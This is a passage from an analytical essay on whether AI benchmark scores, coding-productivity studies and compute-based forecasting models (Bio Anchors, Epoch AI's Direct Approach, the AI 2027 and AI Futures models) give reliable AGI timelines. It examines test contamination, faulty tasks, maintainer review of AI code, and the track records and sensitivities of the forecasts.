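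Such tasks exist because many of the hidden tests are faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Most of the faulty tasks required details that the description left out. With 82 bad tasks out of 500, a model without inside knowledge could hardly score more than about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, which might reflect a shortage of fair tasks left to solve rather than a slowdown in AI progress. Because contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, nobody can recover the trend in ability from the scores alone.

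OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have lax tests that accept incomplete solutions, while others can hardly be solved without a lucky guess or prior knowledge of the answer. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of the top score came from broken ones. A forecast extrapolated from this steep rise would therefore rely partly on scores from broken tasks.

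### Training for the test

Developers can also raise a score without seeing the questions, by choosing training data, prompts and model versions that suit the test. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That version, which Meta had tuned for conversation, came second, while the version it released to the public ranked around thirtieth.

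Few cases are that blatant, and Ho and colleagues found that the advantage on publicised benchmarks amounted to less than three months of progress. But their comparison couldn't detect a broader kind of optimisation. If developers train models heavily on mathematics and programming problems, scores rise on both publicised and obscure tests of those subjects. The models do get better at such problems, but not necessarily at anything else.

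Developers have a strong incentive to work on whatever the popular benchmarks measure, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. This is probably partly because AI is improving very quickly and partly because developers are good at raising the scores they target.

### What a high score stands for

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. Humanity's Last Exam shows why this matters, because its name suggests that a model that passes it needs no further testing. The best score on it was 8% in early 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% in August 2027, but that gives little reason to expect AGI then.

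Part of the rise comes from how people made and ran the test. The exam's makers threw out questions that leading models of the time could answer, so those models were bound to score low. The later score also comes from a model with tools, which typically include web search, while the models of early 2025 had to rely on memory. The rest is presumably a large and real improvement, and the best models have become very good at answering hard academic questions.

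Every question on Humanity's Last Exam has a short answer that somebody already knows, while most jobs consist of other kinds of work. "Humanity's Last Exam", the paper that introduced the test, states that a high score would not by itself show that a system could do research on its own or that it was AGI. The best score at the time was 8%, so this caveat was not a response to high scores.

### Having a skill and acquiring one

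François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a more radical objection in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task, however impressive, isn't intelligence, because developers can produce almost any amount of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A simplified version of his formula is:

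intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is how far the task differs from what the system has already encountered. Suppose two students both score 90% on a language exam, one after 100 hours of study and the other after 1,000. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent, other things being equal. Ordinary benchmarks don't show this kind of difference because they measure only the skill in the top half of the formula.

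Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI, to measure the ability to solve new problems without special knowledge or memorised answers. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each puzzle has its own rule.

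Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored about 5%. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% when it used about 170 times as much computation. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules or apply them differently depending on context. Leading models scored in the low single digits at first, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85% in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3 followed a month later. It is a set of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the aim by experimenting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Leading models scored below 1% at launch.

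Models took five years to score well on the first version of ARC-AGI and less than one year on the second, so a low score at launch is poor evidence that present methods can't solve a benchmark. High scores are also hard to interpret, because developers can generate practice puzzles in bulk once the format is public, and o3 had trained on some of the public puzzles. This practice adds to the experience term in the denominator of Chollet's formula, which scores on the first two versions don't take into account. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring efficiency because it counts actions, but it still leaves out everything the model learned before the game started.

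Chollet's definition also differs from defining AGI as the ability to do most cognitive work. A system could be a slow learner by his standard and still do most jobs if its developers had trained it on nearly everything those jobs involve. The difference matters more when more of a job consists of learning things that nobody could have put in the training data. Some researchers think AGI needs continual learning because jobs require this kind of learning.

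### A profile of human abilities

The psychometric score that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed covers more than any single benchmark does. The breakdown is more informative than the totals of 27% and 57%. Each domain is worth up to 10 points:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
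| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The total score rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that rate it would reach 100% around the start of 2029, but this is a doubtful forecast of AGI because three of the ten domains didn't improve at all. Those three are worth 30 points in total and GPT-5 scored 7, so reaching 100% would require another 23 points from them. Reading, writing and mathematics had reached their maximum scores and couldn't add any more.

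Those flat lines are also weak evidence, because each has only two data points and developers may have put little effort into these abilities until recently. The score for reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7 points in the same period. The total score is a poor basis for extrapolation because it rises while models catch up in the easier domains, and that rise doesn't show how long the others will take.

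### Scores that rise together

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, and Ho and colleagues could predict most scores fairly well from one number per model. This is a good reason to doubt that each score reflects only leaked answers or narrow training, because then a model's result in chemistry would be little help in predicting its result in programming. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, and many take this as evidence of a general mental ability.

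This rules out the view that benchmark progress is only a collection of tricks. It is weaker evidence for general ability in the sense AGI requires, because scores can also rise together when they share a cause. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies, for example, both increase with age. Newer models have more compute and better data, and their developers have worked on all the popular subjects at once. That alone would produce a strong correlation between scores on different benchmarks across old and new models.

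The correlation also covers only tested abilities, and most benchmarks use tasks that are quick to score. METR's November 2026 update found rapid gains on checkable tasks and poor results on tasks that need judgement. The profile of GPT-5 shows a similar gap, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Benchmark scores therefore do seem to reflect a general factor, but it may be much less general than the one psychologists measure in people.

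### Code that passes its tests

Programming is the best field for comparing benchmarks with real work, because it has many benchmarks and detailed records of what people do. METR (2026) compared the automatic grading in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into a project. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each request.

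Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests. The models scored 24 points lower on average by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. Some of the rejected code was merely clumsy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the bug.

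A constant gap of this kind would delay a forecast without changing the slope of the trend, but METR is least sure about the slope. Acceptance by maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but when METR used only the record-setting models, the difference fell to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. The study also included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The models had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

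Several newer benchmarks build the maintainer's standard into the test. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote realistic requests and detailed marking criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. The requests are informal, and the model has to infer much of what the user wants. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, a thorough programmer would fix both. A solution that fails any of the compulsory criteria scores zero.

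The stricter marking made a big difference to how far apart the models looked:

| Version of the test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.5% | 44.2% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% | 42.8% | 26.3% | 17.7% |

Kimi K3 scored about four fifths as much as Claude Opus 5.5 on the older version, but only about two fifths as much on the newer one. The models were the same, so a claim that one model is "nearly as good" as another can depend on how strictly the answers are graded. Two weeks later, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

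These scores are weighted marks, so 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 45.5% of the changes. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such products. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the previous version, is labelled "Not enough info". Still, the newer test seems closer to real programming than one that spells out every requirement, and the best models could still improve on it a lot.

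### Trials with working programmers

Even good code might not save time if people have to spend hours explaining the task and checking the result. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The best models at the time could solve around half of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

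That result is out of date because today's tools are far better. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, which are exactly the tasks that would have shown the largest gain. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which can't have helped.)

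As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to recruit people for these trials who will work without it. A forecaster therefore can't extrapolate from the change between "19% slower" and "18% faster". The trials show that benchmark scores were a poor guide to time saved in early 2025, but it isn't clear from them how large the gap between scores and time saved is now.

### From more code to more software

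Records of ordinary work avoid this problem because nobody has to give up their tools. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed about 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 as they adopted successive kinds of AI tool. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

The gain from coding agents shrinks at each stage of production. According to a summary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), agents that work alongside a programmer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Many more new apps appeared in app stores from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase.

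Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain this by estimating how easily AI's coding can replace the human work that comes later, such as reviewing, combining and releasing the code. Their estimate of this elasticity of substitution is 0.25, which is low. At zero, extra code would be worthless without a matching increase in human work. A standard economic formula shows what 0.25 implies. If coding and the later human work matter equally (an assumption made here only for illustration), then:

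output = (½ × coding^−3 + ½ × later work^−3)^(−1/3)

Each quantity is measured relative to its level before AI, and the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity. If coding rises by 180%, to 2.8, and later work stays at 1, output rises by 24%, to 1.24. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26%. If AI raised coding by 180% and also doubled later work, output would rise by 127%.

As in this example, output can stay nearly flat while AI gets much better at one stage, then rise quickly once AI can handle the next stage. Slow growth in an economic measure such as software releases is therefore weak evidence that AI's abilities are growing slowly.

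Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, draws a more optimistic conclusion from similar data (Kwa 2026). Staff at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa put this figure into several economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled the researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with him. He assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, which is a strong assumption for AI-written code. In the study of 100,000 developers, an increase in lines of about 8.4-fold came with only 20% more releases. Anthropic may get more out of its extra code than a typical software team does, but the number of lines doesn't measure that.

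### Failures of ability and delays in adoption

The shortfall in finished software could mean either that AI's work isn't good enough, or that it is good enough but organisations haven't yet adapted to it. Only the first explanation is direct evidence about how close AI is to human ability. METR's study of maintainers isolates the first explanation fairly well, because it applied both standards to the same code and no company had to reorganise anything.

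Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found signs of both at 718 firms. They used 300 million records of coding, task tracking and calendar events, and relied on differences in when firms adopted AI. Coding became more productive, but not all of the gain reached firms' output. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer, possibly because there were too few reviewers for all the new code. A larger share of changes also needed revision and reviewers made more comments, which suggests that the code itself was often not good enough.

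The flat use of new apps is weak evidence for either explanation. People have limited time for apps, so a large number of new ones could go unused whether they were good or bad.

Slow adoption may not explain the whole review bottleneck. Reviewing code and deciding what to build are both cognitive work, which an AGI would be able to do at least as well as the people now doing it. Firms may still need people for these jobs because AI does them worse, in which case AI falls short of AGI there, however good its code is. But firms may also keep people on out of habit or for legal reasons, and then the bottleneck isn't evidence of what AI can do. The published data don't separate these cases. An experiment that replaced human reviewers with AI would be more informative than another count of lines written.

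### New discoveries

Measuring discoveries partly avoids the problem of adoption, because a proof is valid and a security flaw is real whether or not any firm changes how it works. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collects public records of discoveries and checks whether the rate of discovery changed around January 2026.

The sharpest change was in the number of security flaws disclosed. The makers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts internet traffic, disclosed six in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. For cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, the number rose from nine in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. Many of these flaws are minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating. Across all software, the number of known flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six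 months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by 10%. That gap could close, since attackers may exploit more of the flaws later.

The number of combinatorics papers posted each month to the main preprint server for mathematics roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743. More papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries, so METR also checked several famous lists of open problems. It found that AI had helped solve three of the problems in 2026, and called this weak evidence of acceleration.

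METR found that improvements in algorithmic efficiency have not clearly accelerated. It looked at seven long-running records, including the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard and the playing strength of the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. AI had contributed to only two of the seven, and its contributions were not unusually large.

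This is puzzling because a program can check most of these results automatically, and AI usually does best on tasks that can be checked that way. One possible reason is money. Anthropic alone has promised up to $100 million in free use of a model to find and fix security flaws, and nobody has spent anything like that on Stockfish. AI companies may also be finding better algorithms and keeping them secret, since more efficient training is worth a great deal to them. Or these problems may be harder for AI than finding bugs. If money or secrecy explains the flat records, they are weak evidence about what AI can do. But if the problems are harder, then being easy to check isn't enough to make a task feasible for AI. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development would then have reason to worry, because making algorithms more efficient is a large part of that work.

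## Forecasting models built on compute and trend lines, and their record

A forecaster who wants to derive a date for AGI from a trend has to choose a threshold, such as an amount of compute, a level of loss, or a share of a programmer's work. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model (2020) compares AI with the human brain. Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) estimates how low a model's loss must be for its writing to pass as an expert's. The models that AI Futures built for *AI 2027*, and has revised several times since, extend trends in AI's software work and include the effect of AI speeding up the research that improves it.

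### Biological anchors

Cotra's forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate how much training compute AGI would take with the methods of 2020.
2. Project how much compute developers can buy each year, using trends in spending and chip prices.
3. Multiply this by the gains from better methods. The result is effective compute, the amount of compute that would have given the same performance with the old methods.
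4. Find the year in which effective compute passes the requirement.

Nobody knew how to do the first step, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses. One was the amount of computation that all animal brains have carried out over the course of evolution. Others started from the human brain and assumed the AI would have to plan anywhere from seconds to years ahead. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, complain that the combined estimate covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra's median date was about 2053.

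Critics of the Bio Anchors forecast mostly attacked its stranger guesses, but these hardly affected the result. Scott Alexander explains in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel out, so a forecast based only on a human brain that plans hours or days ahead gives almost the same date.

Alexander blames the error on algorithmic progress, the gains from better methods. His comparison draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data:

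| Growth per year | Training compute | Gains from better methods | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | about 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× |
| Epoch AI's figures | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× |

The gap between GPT-3 and the estimated requirement was about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. Correcting only the figure for methods gives 13 years, while correcting only the figure for compute gives 18. This calculation leaves out much of Cotra's model, but it supports Alexander's diagnosis.

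Cotra had based her figure on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. She lowered that rate because researchers can make faster progress on a narrow test than on something as broad as AGI. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

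In 2023, Tom Davidson extended her model by letting AI speed up AI research, which moved the median to 2043. He kept a similar estimate of algorithmic progress. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested another explanation, that social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance. If Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to do so, since hardly any other studies existed. The reader answered that she did have freedom, because she later shortened her forecast to 2040 by changing about five other things. Nobody can test this theory about her motives, but the exchange shows that one model can produce many defensible dates.

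The corrected date of 2030 isn't evidence that the model works. Alexander notes that it matches the current mood among forecasters, but those forecasters could be wrong too. Events since 2020 have tested how fast effective compute grows. They haven't tested how much of it AGI needs, because nobody has built AGI. (Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether short forecasts are plausible.)

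The model was also too confident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had objected that Cotra used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. A range of values would have shown how much the date depended on those inputs.

### From loss to passing as an expert

The Direct Approach is the most explicit attempt to forecast AGI from a scaling law. Barnett and Besiroglu start from the idea that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert. They then ask how much text a judge would have to read to tell the two apart.

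Excess loss, the part of the loss above the floor E, measures how far a model's predictions are from the true probabilities. It is also roughly the amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities. A human judge notices only a fraction of this evidence and needs more text. For a judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure, the calculation comes to:

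tokens needed ≈ 1.76 × S / (L − E)

L − E is the excess loss, and S, the slowdown factor, is how many times more text a human needs than the ideal judge. Chinchilla has an excess loss of about 0.25, so an ideal judge would need around seven tokens to identify its writing. With a slowdown factor of 53, a human would need about 380 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

To set the target, Epoch AI chose scientific papers, on the grounds that AI able to produce real scientific work would probably transform the economy. It polled its own staff for the two unknowns. The median slowdown factor was 53, and the range for the required length had a midpoint of about 21,000 tokens, several times longer than an average paper. The rest is arithmetic:

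1. The excess loss has to fall to 1.76 × 53 / 21,000, or about 0.0044.
2. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the cheapest way to get there is a model with about 4 × 10^15 parameters, trained on about 5 × 10^18 tokens.
3. Multiplying these together, and then by six, gives about 10^35 operations.

That is around 200 billion times Chinchilla's compute and three million times its training text. Better methods could lower both figures, but an extrapolation this long is very sensitive to its inputs. Because excess loss falls slowly as compute grows, making the required text ten times longer raises the compute needed about three-million-fold. Epoch AI's central estimates of the slowdown factor run from about 10 to 290, a range that changes the compute estimate by more than nine orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI says it has no reliable data on this factor. Barnett and Besiroglu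 propose measuring it with an experiment in which people try to tell human text from a model's.

The requirement also depends on the fitted constants. Besiroglu and colleagues later fitted corrected values to the same experiments, and with these the requirement falls to around 10^32 operations, hundreds of times less. The target is about a seventh of the standard error in the estimated floor, so nobody could check from the loss alone whether a model had reached it.

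### Why the answer may be an upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound on the compute AGI would need, because copying experts perfectly is harder than matching their ability. A Go program can play extremely well while making moves no human would make. A language model has to learn experts' favourite phrases and spelling mistakes before its text becomes indistinguishable from theirs, even though these don't improve the work.

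The argument is sound given its assumptions, but the upper bound is less certain than it looks. It holds only if the scaling law continues across all those orders of magnitude, and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted that law to internet text, which is mostly not science. A judge who doesn't repeat the experiments could also mistake a paper's invented results for real ones, even with the unlimited time and choice of tools that Barnett and Besiroglu allow. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) sensibly describes the output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

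To forecast dates, Epoch AI combined the compute requirement with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. It first lowered the requirement, because a forecast needs a central estimate rather than a maximum. On a logarithmic scale, it shrank the requirement's distance from 10^25 operations to five sevenths of its original length, so a requirement of 10^35 becomes roughly 10^32. Lowering the requirement makes sense, but Epoch AI gives no evidence for the fraction it chose.

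The forecast was for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution if people used it widely. The median date was 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The long tail comes partly from a limit on spending. In the middle of Epoch AI's range, a single training run can cost at most about 0.14% of world output, or $165 billion at the 2023 level. If that isn't enough, further progress depends on better methods, cheaper chips and economic growth.

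Epoch AI said that these figures illustrate what extrapolation implies and aren't its overall view. They have almost no track record yet, since even a 2035 arrival would be consistent with them. One input that can already be checked is the rate at which methods improve. The model assumed that they improve roughly twofold a year, which is closer than Cotra's figure to the threefold rate that Crox used, but still too low.

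### The AI Futures models

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate programming in early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. They called 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

AI Futures replaced the forecasting model behind the scenario in December 2025. The new model simulates progress in stages. AI first takes over coding, reaching a milestone called the automated coder when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. AI then improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Better AI speeds up the search for better methods, which produces better AI. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because AI speeds up research less before that milestone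 in the new model.

AI Futures' model has 33 adjustable inputs, but one of them, whether each doubling of METR's time horizons gets easier than the last, could outweigh most of the others. It affects the forecast date because AI Futures extrapolated those time horizons to decide how capable an automated coder must be. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this input alone could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has only eight inputs, doesn't rely on time horizons in this way, and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

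By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had largely accepted this criticism. It wrote that nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder needs, or even whether any finite one would do. It added two other ways of setting the threshold: the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Uplift got the most weight, and a simple version needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20:

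doublings needed = log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2

At five months per doubling, this gives spring 2028. In the full model, the doublings speed up. According to a reader who quoted the AI Futures Project's website, the project's median for this method was October 2027.

The choice of final level matters less here than with time horizons, because raising it from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by only about four months. The date depends more on the starting level. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, moves the date to 2030. Starting from 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey, would make it earlier, in late 2027, with the same doubling time.

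All three ways of setting the threshold gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. But this agreement is only weak support for the dates, since the same people chose the inputs for each. The group tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs, but acknowledged that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

### How *AI 2027* compares with events

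*AI 2027* contains many predictions specific enough to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared them with what happened by the end of 2025 and concluded that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. Some examples show how mixed the results were:

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
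| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The first prediction was that scores would rise 13 points, to 85%. They rose only 2.5 points, but the test's faulty tasks made 85% almost unreachable for a model that hadn't memorised answers.

The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which prediction is used. The curve in the published chart reached a four-hour time horizon too early, and actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as on that curve. But the curve contained a mistake. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasting model itself, or almost exactly on schedule. The published curve's failure is therefore weak evidence about the model's accuracy, although most readers saw only the curve.

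The scenario's prediction of how much AI would speed up software research got the lowest grade, about 17%. Replying to criticism on the blog Second Thoughts, the forecasters disputed that this meant progress was 17% as fast as expected. Much of the shortfall arose because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up that already existed when the scenario began.

An outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the predictions for mid-2025 were only about a month late. AI Futures has since raised its own grade, to 75% in July 2026 and 70% to 90% in August. Benjamin Todd's plain extrapolation, published a month before the scenario, was too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) acknowledges that his "continuation of trend" for the end of 2026 had already fallen behind.

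The scenario has done well for such a detailed forecast, even allowing for the fact that its main graders also wrote it. But revenue and company valuations are poor measures of how close AI is to human ability. The predictions tested so far also cover only the period before AI was supposed to be doing most AI research. The scenario's rapid rise to superintelligence depends on AI speeding up its own development after that point, so being roughly right about 2025 is weak support for it.

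### The forecast of November 2026

The latest version came out on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will meet a stricter target than AGI before 2028, surpassing top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

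They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

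These dates agree quite closely, but most of the methods rely on evidence from the same company over the same few months. If Anthropic's progress was unusual, or METR measured it badly, all the dates are likely to be wrong in the same direction. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

The February date deserves particular suspicion. The August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive. Keeping only the runs that match the observation is right if the model is sound and the world is on one of its faster paths, but if the model is wrong, those runs match only because their errors happened to produce the right number. Lifland and colleagues think something in the model was wrong, but they couldn't establish what.

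The forecasts have also changed substantially in less than a year. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 at the start of the year and mid-2028 by April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). As late as August, he gave only even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029. The group has moved its dates in both directions. It is reasonable to revise forecasts on new evidence, but shifts of a year or more within months are a reason not to put much confidence in the next date.

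In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) makes two objections to the model itself. One is that Anthropic may have sharply increased the compute it uses for experiments. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling that compute relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.24 with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more compute, so the 1.7-fold figure may overstate AI's contribution.

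Tadepalli's other objection matters more for AGI. The AI Futures model treats the step from automating AI research to matching experts at everything as more research of the same kind. People who expect AGI much later usually disagree, because other fields may need data that AI researchers can't generate on their own computers. Faster progress at Anthropic isn't evidence about that step, so someone could accept every figure in the November forecast and still think AGI is decades away.

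### Whether the inputs can keep growing

All these models depend on continued growth in compute, which faces no obvious physical barrier before 2030. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) considered limits on electricity, chip production, data and the speed of communication between chips, and concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Reaching that level from 10^26 in 2025 requires growth of about 4.6-fold a year, within the recent range of four- to sixfold.

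However, developers may choose not to train models that large. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess in February 2026 was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, though they were very unsure. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Training runs can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of the total, so they cannot do so indefinitely.

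A moderate slowdown would delay the forecast dates by about a year or less. In the corrected version of the biological anchors, about five of the twelve orders of magnitude remain at the end of 2026. Closing this gap would take about five years at recent growth rates, six if training compute grows only 2.6-fold a year, and eleven if it stops growing. AI Futures reached a similar result with its own model. At 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, progress from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and research staff shifted this period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

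A loss of funding could cause a larger slowdown. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guessed that a collapse in AI investment would cause a delay of only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy the data centres cheaply and carry on. A reader objected that nobody would then build new chip factories, so the amount of compute added each year would stop growing. The objection is a good one, because the models depend on exponential growth in compute, which existing data centres can't provide.

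Data is harder to include in these models. The Direct Approach calculation requires millions of times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on, and developers may use up the high-quality public text by 2032. AI Futures gives data no separate input in its model and assumes that data improves in step with methods. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, makes his own forecast slightly later because of this, particularly in case AI-generated data proves a poor substitute.

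A slowdown in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers need compute to test new methods. The eleven years in the example would then be an underestimate.

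## Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

A formal model contains only the inputs its builders thought of. People can also weigh things that are hard to put into a formula, such as how long a research problem has gone unsolved, so asking many of them might correct for what the models leave out. Several groups have tried this, and the middle dates they report for something like AGI run from 2030 to 2116.

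### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey is by Grace and colleagues. In autumn 2023, they contacted people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Each question went to only some respondents. The question about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people got 1,714 answers, and the one about machines doing every occupation got 774.

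Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which they thought an outcome had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's estimates and then averaged the curves. The average curve for machines outperforming humans at every task reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

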